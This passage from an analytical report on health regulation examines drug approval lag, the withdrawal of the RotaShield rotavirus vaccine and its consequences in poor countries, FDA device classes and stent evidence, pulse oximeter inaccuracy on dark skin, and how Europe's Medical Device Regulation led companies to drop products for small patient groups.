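The clearest differences in this literature are between diseases. Americans with heart disease, asthma or epilepsy waited years longer for new drugs than people with infections. Of eleven epilepsy drugs that either country approved between 1960 and early 1979, only one reached the United States first. The value of the lost time varied even more. Sun and Philipson estimate that access a year earlier was worth $8 billion to breast cancer patients taking trastuzumab and $310 million to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma patients taking rituximab. These are totals across all patients, so the figure for a common disease will be larger than for a rare one even if each patient loses the same amount.

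Fixed compliance costs could keep a useful drug for a rare disease off the American market altogether, and by the late 1970s critics were calling such products "orphan drugs". Gieringer reports that some patients got around the FDA by travelling abroad or buying unapproved drugs on the black market, but he gives no figures on how rich or poor they were.

None of these studies breaks down the lag by income or race, and because of how patents worked, poor patients may not have suffered most from it. An American patent then lasted 17 years, and the term kept running while the company tested the drug and waited for approval. Wardell found that the average time left on the patent at approval fell from 13.8 years in 1966 to 8.9 years in 1977. A slow approval therefore shortened the period of high prices more than it delayed cheap copies. Patients who could pay the launch price lost several years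 of treatment, but those who had to wait for a generic may have lost much less, at least until 1984, when Congress let companies recover part of the lost patent time.

Generic drugs were also delayed, and it is easier to say who paid for that delay. It was most expensive for people who paid for their own prescriptions, and it protected patients from very little, because they had already taken the original drugs for years. The FDA has to approve each manufacturer's copy, and in 2015 the median wait was 42 months, according to Mulligan. A single generic sold for only 6% less than the brand, but with two on the market the discount was 48%. After 2017 the agency gave priority to drugs with few competitors, and monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73. Retail drug prices, which had been rising faster than inflation, fell behind it. Mulligan cautions that changes in Medicaid, the public insurance program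 for people on low incomes, could explain part of the fall.

The choice of units also affects how much each person's losses count. In his vaccine estimate, Mulligan values a death from COVID-19 at $2.1 million, instead of the $9.8 million he would use for an average American, because most of the victims were old or already ill and had fewer healthy years left. Many economists would defend this, but it means that a death caused by delay counts for about a fifth as much when the victim is frail.

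Approval is also only the first step in getting a drug to a patient. An uninsured person with high blood pressure in 1975 might not have seen a doctor at all, and so would have gained nothing from faster FDA approval. Measuring how much the lag affected such people would require data on who received each drug, by income and race, in the years after its approval. The drug lag studies used approval dates, total sales and national death rates. They also covered only rich countries, although an American decision can delay a drug or vaccine in places where far more people need it.

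## The rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in the United States in 1999

The withdrawal of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, was an American safety decision that affected children elsewhere. Rotavirus causes vomiting and diarrhea, and nearly every child catches it by the age of five. It kills through dehydration, so a child who gets fluids in time usually recovers. In the 1990s it killed 20 to 40 American children a year, out of about 3.5 million who fell ill. *Global illness and deaths caused by rotavirus disease in children* (Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it caused 352,000 to 592,000 deaths a year worldwide, the vast majority in poor countries.

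Albert Kapikian, of the US National Institutes of Health, created the vaccine from a monkey virus in the mid-1980s. The drug company Merck turned it down because it saw almost no demand in rich countries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine*. Roger Glass, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), then calculated from hospital records that rotavirus was costing the United States $1 billion a year in hospital visits and missed work. Another company, Wyeth, licensed the vaccine in 1988 and later sold it to Americans as RotaShield for $38 a dose.

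### Fifteen reports

In trials, RotaShield prevented 80% to 100% of severe rotavirus cases. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had an intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants who got a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the trials were too small to reliably detect a risk of one in 10,000, which would be expected to cause only one extra case. The FDA approved RotaShield on August 31, 1998, and the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

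By July 7, 1999, after Americans had used about 1.5 million doses, the national database of suspected vaccine injuries had received 15 reports of blockages. Some studies suggested that this was no more than would be expected by chance, but officials were already watching for this problem and knew that the database missed many cases. On July 16 the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine. Its investigations found that the risk of a blockage was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, according to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield) and Intussusception*. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October, and the CDC's advisers cancelled their recommendation to use it. Post-market monitoring found this rare injury in less than a year, compared with about five years for Vioxx.

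Estimates of the risk fell as researchers collected more data. The CDC first estimated one blockage in every 2,500 to 5,000 vaccinated infants, and its main study later estimated one in 4,670 to 9,474. By September 2001, a panel of experts had settled on about one in 10,000, as Peter and Myers (2002) report in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*. Some researchers suspected that the vaccine mostly brought forward blockages that would have happened anyway, an idea the panel found intriguing but unproven.

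### The same sum in two countries

A committee of the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, in *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011), reconstructed the American decision from evidence available in 1999. It assumed that 3 million of the 4 million infants born each year would get the vaccine, that it would be 90% effective, that it would cause a blockage in one infant in 7,000, and that 1.3% of those with a blockage would die. On these assumptions, about 15 children a year would die with the vaccine on the market and 30 without it. Of the 15, roughly ten would die from rotavirus and five from blockages. There would be 18,300 hospital stays with the vaccine and 55,000 without it.

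On the committee's central estimates, RotaShield did more good than harm even in the United States. More pessimistic figures were also reasonable in 1999. If the vaccine caused a bowel blockage in one in 2,500 infants and rotavirus killed only 20 Americans a year, vaccination would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented.

In developing countries, about one child in 200 died of rotavirus. A World Health Organization (WHO) review found that blockages killed 0.3% of patients in rich countries but as many as 54% in poor ones. The last row of the table uses the 54% figure and the CDC's highest early estimate of the risk, and assumes that the vaccine prevents only half of rotavirus deaths.

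| Per million vaccinated infants | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Deaths from blockages | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, central estimates | 6.8 | 1.9 | +4.9 |
| United States, pessimistic | 4.5 | 5.2 | −0.7 |
| Poor country, pessimistic | 2,500 | 216 | +2,284 |

Between the two pessimistic rows, deaths from blockages rise about 40-fold, but the deaths prevented rise more than 500-fold. This is the case in the gain formula where harm and benefit are both larger for the worst-off group, and here the benefit far outweighs the harm. In the poor country, the vaccine would need to prevent just over 4% of rotavirus deaths to offset the deaths it caused.

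At the time, the bioethicist Charles Weijer calculated that RotaShield would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year in the worst case, compared with 600,000 from rotavirus, according to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. His worst case was too low, because on the figures in the last row, vaccinating 100 million infants would cause about 21,600 deaths, though it would still prevent 250,000.

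The CDC said it ended its recommendation because intussusception is serious and because people believed that rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. Yet 55,000 American children were still hospitalized with rotavirus each year, and a CDC expert told the 2001 workshop that Americans made relatively little use of oral rehydration.

The risks also varied within the United States. Thomas Saari, a Wisconsin pediatrician, pointed out at the workshop that treating a blockage takes experienced radiologists and pediatric surgeons, who may be hard to find in rural or underserved areas. Families there might also have more trouble getting a dehydrated child to a hospital in time, so it is unclear from the committee's national averages whether they had more or less to gain from the vaccine than other Americans.

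### Why poor countries did not use it

No American law stopped India or Ghana from licensing RotaShield, but Wyeth stopped making it and no other company was ready to take over. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine committee thought liability and money had almost certainly influenced Wyeth's decision to withdraw the vaccine. Selling it abroad would also have carried legal risk, because a company would struggle to defend a product it had withdrawn at home for injuring infants.

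The Los Angeles Times reported that health officials in Africa and Asia worried about being seen as a "dumping ground" for a vaccine that rich countries had discarded. Parents there could ask why a vaccine considered too dangerous for American infants was good enough for theirs. Weijer thought the unfairness lay in applying the American standard where rotavirus killed one child in 200, and called this "imperialistic".

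The two sides meant different things by a single standard. One meaning is a limit on injuries per million children, which gives RotaShield the same result in every country. The other is that the vaccine must do more good than harm to the children who get it, which can be true in some countries and not others. The second is easier to defend, because a limit on injuries ignores the children who die without the vaccine. But a health minister will still find it hard to act on when most parents have never heard of rotavirus.

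WHO advises governments on which vaccines to include in their national programs, but it cannot license vaccines. United Nations agencies rely on its approval, called prequalification, when they buy vaccines for poor countries. Experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2000 agreed that the RotaShield episode should not discourage further studies of rotavirus vaccines, and that failing to conduct them would be unethical. This supported more research but gave little political protection to any minister who wanted to use RotaShield immediately.

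The experts had reason to want more research because nobody had tested how well RotaShield worked in Africa or Asia. Oral vaccines against polio and cholera had worked less well in poor countries, where an earlier rotavirus vaccine that did well in Finland had also given little or no protection. A vaccine that barely worked would not have met even the 4% threshold. Umesh Parashar, a CDC epidemiologist, suggested that RotaShield might have attracted more enthusiasm, and perhaps a push to license it independently, if developing countries had tested it at the same time as the United States. China did act independently, with a vaccine based on a lamb virus, but there was very little evidence on its safety or effectiveness.

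Schwartz (2012) studied transcripts of the American meetings and interviewed six former CDC officials and advisers. He concluded that the consequences for other countries were unintended but foreseen. The FDA and CDC are responsible for protecting Americans, and the committee that reconstructed the decision did not count foreign deaths because they were outside the FDA's authority. But other governments treat American decisions as a signal. A Merck director told the Los Angeles Times that FDA approval would probably speed up acceptance of the company's rotavirus vaccine abroad. US clearance can also speed up the acceptance of medical AI abroad.

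### Ten more years

Merck and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) were already developing rotavirus vaccines. To rule out a risk like RotaShield's, each company now needed a trial with at least 60,000 infants. Merck tested its vaccine, RotaTeq, on more than 69,000 infants in 11 industrialized countries, and GSK tested Rotarix on 63,000 in Finland and Latin America. By 2004, Merck had reportedly spent $800 million on its vaccine and GSK about $500 million.

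Merck ran its trial only in places where it was confident that doctors would quickly detect and treat any blockage. This protected the infants in the trial but again left Africa and Asia without data of their own. Mexico licensed Rotarix in 2004 and the United States licensed RotaTeq in 2006. WHO at first recommended the vaccines only for regions where companies had tested them, such as Europe and Latin America. Trials in Africa and Asia followed. In June 2009, almost ten years after the CDC suspended RotaShield, WHO recommended rotavirus vaccination for every country (Gavi, *Decision could help protect millions of children in Africa and Asia*, 2009).

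Price was another obstacle. RotaTeq cost $180 for three doses in the United States. Brazil was offered Rotarix for $7 a dose, but even that was more than Cambodia or Laos spent per person on health in a year, according to Parry, in *New vaccines to boost child care in developing countries*. Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines, agreed in November 2006 to support the new rotavirus vaccines. Merck had already begun supplying RotaTeq for all newborns in Nicaragua in October, the same year the vaccine reached the American market.

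### How many children died in the meantime

*The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update* describes the gap between RotaShield and its successors as "seven years and several million deaths". Bhan and Green (2011) write in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* that the vaccine might have prevented most of the roughly 500,000 deaths a year in Africa and Asia. Neither statement is a good estimate of how many deaths resulted from the withdrawal. The first includes everyone who died of rotavirus, and the second holds only if a highly effective vaccine would have reached nearly every child.

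Even the number of rotavirus deaths is uncertain. According to Parashar, in *Rotavirus and Severe Childhood Diarrhea*, the central estimate of 440,000 a year came from multiplying all childhood deaths from diarrhea (2.1 million) by rotavirus's share of hospital stays for diarrhea (about 22%). The result is accurate only if rotavirus causes the same share of diarrhea deaths as of hospital stays. A 1985 estimate was about twice as high.

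The number of deaths RotaShield would have prevented also depends on how many children would have received it and how well it would have worked. BioCentury's *RotaShield* reports that the vaccine prevented about 61% of rotavirus illness in one later trial in Africa, which used a new schedule with the first dose soon after birth. Suppose it would have prevented 60% of rotavirus deaths among vaccinated children. If 60% of the children at risk had received it for seven years, it would have saved about 1.1 million lives. But hepatitis B vaccines took 20 years to become affordable in poor countries. If RotaShield had spread that slowly and reached an average of 5% of children over the same period, it would have saved about 92,000. The number of lives lost because of the withdrawal could lie anywhere in this range, or below it if poor countries would not have bought the vaccine at all.

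### The case for the withdrawal

American officials were also worried about public confidence in other vaccines. Schwartz found that this concern strongly influenced their decision, at a time of several unrelated vaccine controversies. The argument is a serious one, because by the committee's central estimate keeping RotaShield would have saved about 15 American lives a year, and a small drop in vaccination against more dangerous diseases could have cancelled that out. Nobody estimated how large the drop would be. Officials could also have made the vaccine optional or recommended it only for infants at high risk, though Wyeth might not have kept producing it for such a small market.

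Trust matters in poor countries too, and RotaShield would have been harder to monitor there. Researchers in New Delhi looked for hospitalized cases of intussusception in an area with 48,000 infants and found none. Either the condition was rare, or families were not bringing affected children to a hospital. If the vaccine had been more dangerous in India than in the United States, people might not have noticed for years.

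Some researchers thought that RotaShield would be safer if infants got it in their first two months. WHO's safety committee considered this in December 2005 and found the evidence insufficient, because too few American infants had received the vaccine that early. According to WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* (2009), the committee added that many countries would find it extremely difficult to keep to a strict schedule.

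The newer vaccines proved safer. Neither of the large trials found an increase in blockages, but later monitoring in high- and middle-income countries found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, compared with about ten for RotaShield. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* also reports that a study of seven African countries found no significant increase, and that the overall recommendations did not change because the benefits still exceeded the risk.

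For a poor country, though, the extra safety was not worth a long wait. At the experts' figure of one blockage in 10,000 infants, and a 54% death rate among those infants, RotaShield would have caused 54 deaths per million vaccinated. Even a perfectly safe replacement could prevent only those 54 deaths. If RotaShield prevented just half of rotavirus deaths, waiting without a vaccine would have led to 2,500 avoidable deaths for every million infants who could have received it.

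## US medical devices: coronary stents and reclassified products

After RotaShield, a company had to test a new rotavirus vaccine on at least 60,000 infants. Few medical devices need a trial nearly that large. American law sets a device's assurance standard by its risk, so a company can launch some products after little more than registering its factory, while others need a trial with more than a thousand patients. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lighter standard, and Europe long had a lighter standard than the United States for the riskiest devices. Economists have used these changes and the gap with Europe to measure the benefits and drawbacks of strict review.

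### Three classes

Congress created the system in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured several thousand women.

| Class | Examples | Usual premarket review | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Elastic bandages, ventilator tubing | None | No estimate |
| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pumps, soft contact lenses | 510(k) clearance | $24 million and a ten-month delay |
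| III (high risk) | Coronary stents | Premarket approval, with clinical evidence | $75 million |

Under the middle route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually with laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study. Markedly new kinds of device start in Class III because nobody yet knows their risks. Since 1997, however, companies have been able to ask for a lower class straight away.

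The costs come from a 2010 survey in which Josh Makower and two colleagues asked 204 companies for their total FDA-related spending. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, notes that most of these companies were at an early stage, so the averages may not apply to a large manufacturer that files applications every year. Companies that wanted lighter regulation also had a reason to give high figures, and some of the spending probably paid for tests that companies would have run anyway.

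A device's class can determine whether a small group of patients gets it. As a rough illustration, a company that earns a margin of $500 on each patient needs 48,000 patients to recover $24 million for a Class II device, and 150,000 to recover $75 million for a Class III device. A device for a condition that affects 60,000 people would then be worth launching in Class II but not in Class III.

### Stents in the United States and Europe

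A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart. To sell a stent in the United States, a company had to show that the device was safe and effective. In Europe, before a stricter law of 2017, the company could show any of more than 70 private certifiers that the stent was safe and performed as intended, which usually took a smaller and cheaper trial. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to estimate the value of testing. They had monthly prices and sales from 788 hospitals in the United States and five European countries between 2004 and 2013.

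On average, American doctors could choose from 11 stents and European doctors from 39. About four in five of the European products never reached the United States. The rest arrived an average of 10 months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the more advanced stents, which release a drug to limit scar tissue. The gap was smaller within a single hospital, where doctors used about five different stents in the United States and eight in Europe. But in an average month, 49% of the stents European doctors implanted were unavailable to Americans at the time.

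Europeans also had less evidence about the stents they were getting. Companies had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States, compared with 20% in Europe. The median trial had 1,313 patients in the United States and 280 in Europe. The American trials took nine months longer, mainly because they had to recruit more patients.

Grennan and Town used European sales to test whether the larger trials taught doctors anything. They compared stents that were in American trials while on sale in Europe with stents that were not. If the trials were informative, doctors should have settled on how much to use each tested stent as results came in, and cautious doctors should have used these stents more as they became surer of them. Over two years, the variation in the tested stents' market shares around their own averages fell by more than half, and use of these stents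 relative to no stent rose about 2.7-fold. For the other stents, the variation fell by only 15% and use rose by about half.

These differences between the two groups are less than two standard errors and so could be due to chance, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The CoStar stent had done well in small early trials, and Johnson & Johnson bought the technology. Its European sales collapsed when the large American trial showed that it worked less well than existing stents. Grennan and Town also checked artery-widening balloons, which are Class II devices and face similar rules in both regions. On average, the balloons reached the United States without delay, and their sales showed no sign of doctors learning from additional trials.

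Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to find how much testing would most benefit patients and companies in total. The best trials were 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. The actual American lag was so close to this that they could not distinguish US policy from the best policy. European policy was too lax, although Europe partly made up for this by learning from American trials. Without those trials, the benefits of stents in Europe would have been 6.4% lower. American patients therefore waited for results that also helped Europeans, who could already get the stents.

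This is nearly the opposite of Peltzman's conclusion about drugs, but it has the same weakness, because Grennan and Town also infer a product's value from how often doctors choose it. They did check their quality estimates against trial results and found that the stents doctors preferred tended to need fewer repeat procedures.

The best amount of testing also depends on what treatments patients already have. When Grennan and Town reran the model as if no stents had existed before 2004, the best trials were still longer than Europe's, but only by seven or eight months. The gain formula predicts this, because patients lose more by waiting when their existing treatment is worse.

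Patients with unusual arteries had more to lose. The average quality of new stents did not rise over the decade, but patients gained because the number of stents on the European market grew from 38 to 55, and some new designs suited narrow vessels or places where an artery forks. These niche products are the least able to recover a fixed compliance cost. With an additional 12 months of trials, the model predicts 76 new stents over ten years if the trials cost companies nothing, and 32 if they cost $1.6 million a month, a figure from the same 2010 survey. Having 44 fewer stents barely affects the total at first, because the weaker ones disappear first. A patient whose artery forks could still lose the best available option, but such patients are too few to affect the total much.

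The finding that US policy was close to optimal also relies on that survey. If trials cost twice as much as the survey suggests, the best trial length could fall to between seven and nine months. If companies exaggerated their costs, the best length would stay near 17 months.

Better post-market monitoring would have been worth more than any change in the length of trials. Grennan and Town found that doctors learned almost nothing from the ordinary use of stents, since nobody systematically recorded which patients got which stent and how they fared. If doctors had learned as much from monitoring as they did from trials, at no additional cost, total benefits would have been 15% to 18% higher, and there would have been no reason to make premarket trials longer than Europe's. An 18% gain is equivalent to $576 million a year in the United States, but it is probably unachievable, because monitoring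 costs money and doctors do not choose stents at random, which makes it hard to tell whether a bad outcome was due to the stent or to the patient's health.

The study leaves out two important effects. Both regions tested for basic safety, so the study cannot show what would happen without such tests. It also treats the supply of inventions as fixed, so it doesn't count stents that nobody developed because testing was too expensive.

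### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers measured the effect on invention when the FDA, on its own initiative, moved types of device to a lower class. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II, and a larger group, including ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I. He compared each type before and after the change with similar devices that stayed in the same class over the same years. His preferred comparison used devices with similar numbers of patents or injuries beforehand. He also made comparisons with devices for similar conditions and with devices that the FDA reclassified later.

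The method works only if companies did not see the changes coming and adjust early, which seems plausible. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses, partly because the evidence it needed was in confidential company applications. For many of the moves to Class I, it used a scoring formula that companies did not know about. Rogers also found that patent filings followed similar trends in both groups before each change.

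After the FDA moved a type of device from Class III to Class II, companies filed about 20 patents a year for that type, up from eight, and submitted four new devices a year to the agency instead of one. Firms that had never submitted a device before entered the market at a rate of one every two years, up from one every 14. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least experience of the FDA, compared with 50% among the most experienced. The procedures that used these devices did not become cheaper.

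The move from Class II to Class I had a weaker effect on patents. Filings rose by about 60%, but in the preferred comparison this could be due to chance. The number of new firms filing patents rose more clearly, by 72%. Rogers reports that the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, but this figure is a drop of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price, which is closer to a 27% fall in the price itself.

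The price result covers only 15 of 56 device types, the ones Rogers could link to a procedure in the insurance data using a language model. When he used links made by professional medical coders, which covered 48 types, the price drop was about 13%. The data come from employer health plans, so they don't show whether uninsured patients paid less.

### Injuries, lawsuits and the age of a device

When devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year for each type of device in Rogers's preferred comparison, from a base of one every four years. His other two comparisons gave similar estimates but were too imprecise to rule out chance. Rogers concludes that severe injuries did not increase, which is a generous reading of these results. More patients were probably using the devices, so each use may have been no more dangerous than before, but Rogers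 could link only three of the twelve types to procedures, too few to check this.

For devices that moved from Class II to Class I, he estimates that hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and that deaths probably fell too. But before the change, the FDA had received only one report of a hospitalization every seven years for each type of device. Reports could not have fallen from that level by 1.8 a year, his preferred estimate, so they must have risen much faster for the comparison devices.

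Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, suggests a reason in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. He was discussing an earlier version of the study, but the problem also affects the later one. The FDA's database of device injuries began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened in the same period. If the new sources added more reports for the comparison devices, those devices would seem to have become more dangerous. The similar trends beforehand offer little reassurance either, because there were so few reports to compare.

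Rogers replies that the FDA strictly enforces the reporting of serious injuries. He also found a similar decline, after adjusting for how often doctors used the devices, in the 15 device types he could link to procedures. He attributes the decline mainly to legal liability. In the 1990s, many courts held that a company could not be sued over a device that had gone through FDA review, even in Class II. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost this defense and had a stronger reason to prevent injuries. A move from Class III to Class II did not create this incentive because the maker kept the defense.

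Rogers has two pieces of evidence for this. First, large companies, which have more to lose in court, became much more likely to file patents that mention safety, and injuries from their devices fell more than injuries from small companies' devices. Second, safety did not change when the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015. Courts already allowed patients to sue over those devices. The second result also counts against Fiedler's explanation but cannot rule it out, because the reporting system had stopped changing by 2015.

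Liability works less well against a small company, which can go bankrupt instead of paying. Rogers finds that more lawsuits against small device makers ended in bankruptcy after the rules changed, and he suggests requiring such companies to carry insurance. Liability also puts no pressure on a manufacturer when injured patients don't know that the device caused the injury or can't find a lawyer. If most of a company's customers are in that position, removing premarket review may leave them with little protection from either regulation or lawsuits.

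Rogers's other explanation is that premarket review adds less as a device type matures, because doctors and engineers learn how it fails and write this knowledge into technical standards. He compared devices of different ages by the share of their reported problems that were serious. On average, this share no longer rose after a move to Class II if the device type was at least about 30 years old, or after a move to Class I if it was at least about 63. More than 80% of Class III device types are already past the 30-year mark, and a quarter of Class II types are past the 63-year mark.

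These ages would make poor cutoffs for policy. The first comes from a line fitted to a small number of device types, all of which the FDA had already judged suitable for a lighter standard. Fiedler doubts that the Class III results would apply to other Class III devices, which have very different risks. He also considers the overall benefit unclear, because Rogers's early calculations included the value of new patents without properly accounting for the cost of the research behind them.

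### Reconciling the two studies

Stents and ventilator tubing need different standards. A new stent goes into a patient's heart, and neither its maker nor doctors know how well it works until more than a thousand people have received one. Stents had been on the American market for only 10 years when Grennan and Town's data begin. The devices in Rogers's study were mostly older and less dangerous, and another review was less likely to uncover an unknown problem. In the gain formula, q and h were both lower, so the test prevented less harm for the same delay.

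The studies also measure different things, so each leaves out part of the case for the other side. Grennan and Town count the value of knowing whether a stent works, but not the inventions that testing discourages. Rogers counts inventions but has no direct measure of whether the new devices work better for patients. A regulator could act on both results by requiring thorough tests of new high-risk devices and relaxing the rules as evidence builds up. The FDA continues to relax rules this way. In February 2026 it published a further list of Class II devices that it plans to exempt from premarket review (FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2026)).

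Neither study breaks down the gains by patient group. Stent sales do not show whether rural or uninsured Americans suffered more from the 10-month wait, and patent counts do not show whose conditions the new devices treat. Averages can also hide differences in how well a device works for different people.

### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen is in the blood by shining light through the skin. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs oxygen or a hospital bed. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and many oximeters read too high on dark skin, so they can show a safe level when a patient is dangerously short of oxygen.

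Researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that pulse oximeters are less accurate on darker skin, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The problem drew wide attention in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients in the New England Journal of Medicine. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96% oxygen saturation, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from white patients. Healio (2025) reports on a later review, in which 30 of 44 studies found oximeters less accurate on darker skin.

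Oximeters, like most medical AI, go through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to an older one. A new oximeter can therefore have the same error as the older one. In 2013 the FDA recommended that accuracy tests include at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more, but it judged accuracy across the whole group. For a typical fingertip sensor, the limit was a root-mean-square error of 3 percentage points, a measure that gives large errors more weight. Suppose a company tests ten people, and the error is 2 points for the eight with light skin and 5 points for the two with dark skin. The combined error is √((8 × 2² + 2 × 5²)/10), or about 2.9 points, so the device passes.

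Even this recommendation was voluntary. Sleep Review describes a study in which researchers at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere searched the FDA's public summaries of cleared oximeters for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the 2013 advice. Some companies may have tested on dark skin without saying so in the summary, but a hospital choosing an oximeter could not have known that.

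Neither of Rogers's two mechanisms solved the problem. Oximeters had been used in hospitals for decades, and researchers had described the fault early on, but manufacturers had little reason to fix it as long as their devices kept passing. Lawsuits were unlikely to help much either, because when a patient gets oxygen too late because the reading looked normal, the family has no obvious reason to blame the oximeter. Injury reports miss such cases for the same reason.

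The FDA has moved slowly. It issued a warning in 2021, according to MedTech Dive, and expert panels discussed the problem in November 2022 and February 2024. In January 2025 the agency published draft recommendations. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, 2025) asks companies to test on a much larger group with a full range of skin tones and to state on the label whether the device works comparably for all of them. The draft is still not in force, and even the final version will not be binding. A year after publishing the draft, the FDA listed it as "under construction" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). In October 2026 the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

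Some manufacturers have gone ahead without waiting. In July 2026 Philips announced FDA clearance for a sensor that it says has an error of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). The FDA has also cleared a Medtronic system designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Technical obstacles were evidently not the main reason for the delay.

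A stricter standard for new oximeters would probably do little harm to patients with dark skin. While a company tests a better model, hospitals can keep using the ones they have, so patients miss only the improvement during those months. The FDA expects some existing models to pass without major changes, and it plans to review their new labels within 30 days. Taking every untested oximeter off the market would do more harm, because a device that misses some cases is still much better than none. The new tests could also do harm if they raise prices. In a commentary summarized by Medical Brief, Michael Lipnick and colleagues welcome the FDA's draft but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines it. Makers of cheap oximeters might not be able to afford the larger trials, which would hurt clinics in poor countries that depend on these devices.

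The draft also leaves out oximeters sold as general wellness products, which the FDA does not review before sale, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. People with dark skin who rely on these oximeters at home because they cannot easily see a doctor would get no direct protection from the new tests.

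## Europe's stricter device law and products for small patient groups

In 2017 the European Union adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. It replaced the lighter rules under which European doctors had so many coronary stents to choose from. The MDR covers existing products as well as new ones, so companies had to decide whether each device that doctors already relied on was worth certifying again.

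### Two scandals and the new rules

*Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* traces the stricter law to two scandals. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Some metal hip implants shed particles that damaged the tissue around the joint.

The problem with the hips was weak evidence, because companies had launched new designs without large trials. PIP committed fraud, which a trial might not have exposed because the company could have tested implants with the proper gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality controls. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the old law did not generally oblige certifiers to make surprise inspections. The MDR requires them and also demands more clinical evidence. As with the American drug law after thalidomide, part of the new standard had little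 to do with the scandal that prompted it.

For most devices, a company pays a notified body, usually a private certifier authorized by a national government, for approval instead of applying to a European agency. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four risk classes. A new device in the highest class needs a clinical investigation, according to *Validation of CORE-MD PMS Support Tool*, and the certifier may also have to consult outside experts. Makers must keep collecting clinical data after launch, and a certificate lasts at most five years.

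Certifiers also needed new authorization, and their number soon fell from at least 70 under the old law. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* describes a questionnaire that researchers began sending to 40 certifiers in March 2023.

### How recertification ends a small product

Unlike a company launching a new product, the maker of an old one has already spent the money on development, so it only has to ask whether the next five years of sales will pay for the next certificate. It keeps the product if

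5·n·m > R

where

- n is the number of patients a year,
- m is the margin on each patient,
- R is the full cost of recertification, including tests, paperwork and the certifier's fee.

Suppose recertification costs €200,000 (R) and the margin per patient is €50 (m). Both figures are invented. An adult catheter used by 20,000 patients a year earns €5 million over five years, so recertification takes 4% of the margin. A children's version used by 300 patients a year earns €75,000, so the company would lose €125,000 by recertifying it. The company needs 800 patients a year to break even, however safe the catheter is.

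The company could instead charge about €83 more for each child, which is very little for an operation that may save a newborn's life. It might still drop the product, partly because the price is hard to raise. Hospitals often buy under long contracts and receive a fixed payment per operation, and a company that sells across Europe has to negotiate in many countries. Its regulatory staff can also prepare only so many applications, and certifiers have long queues, so it will put the adult catheter first.

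R can also be much larger than €200,000. Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026), in *Orphan medical devices*, report that bringing a high-risk device to market under the MDR can cost more than €10 million. New clinical data are particularly expensive for a rare condition, because a researcher may need several hospitals to find even fifty patients.

### Which products disappeared

Some babies are born with the heart's two main arteries swapped, so blood that has picked up oxygen flows straight back to the lungs. They survive only if blood can mix through an opening between the upper chambers of the heart. If the opening is too small, a cardiologist passes a balloon through it, inflates the balloon and pulls it back to widen the opening.

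Dalla Pozza, Hermann and Haas (2023), in *Balloon-Atrioseptostomy in Small Children Using an Embolectomy Catheter*, report that companies had withdrawn several of the balloons made for this procedure and that only one remained available. They successfully treated one premature baby with a catheter designed for removing blood clots. One success is weak evidence that the substitute is safe. Companies also withdraw products because of manufacturing faults or poor sales, so the MDR may not explain all of these withdrawals. To the extent that it does, a law meant to improve the evidence behind devices led doctors to use one that nobody had tested for the purpose.

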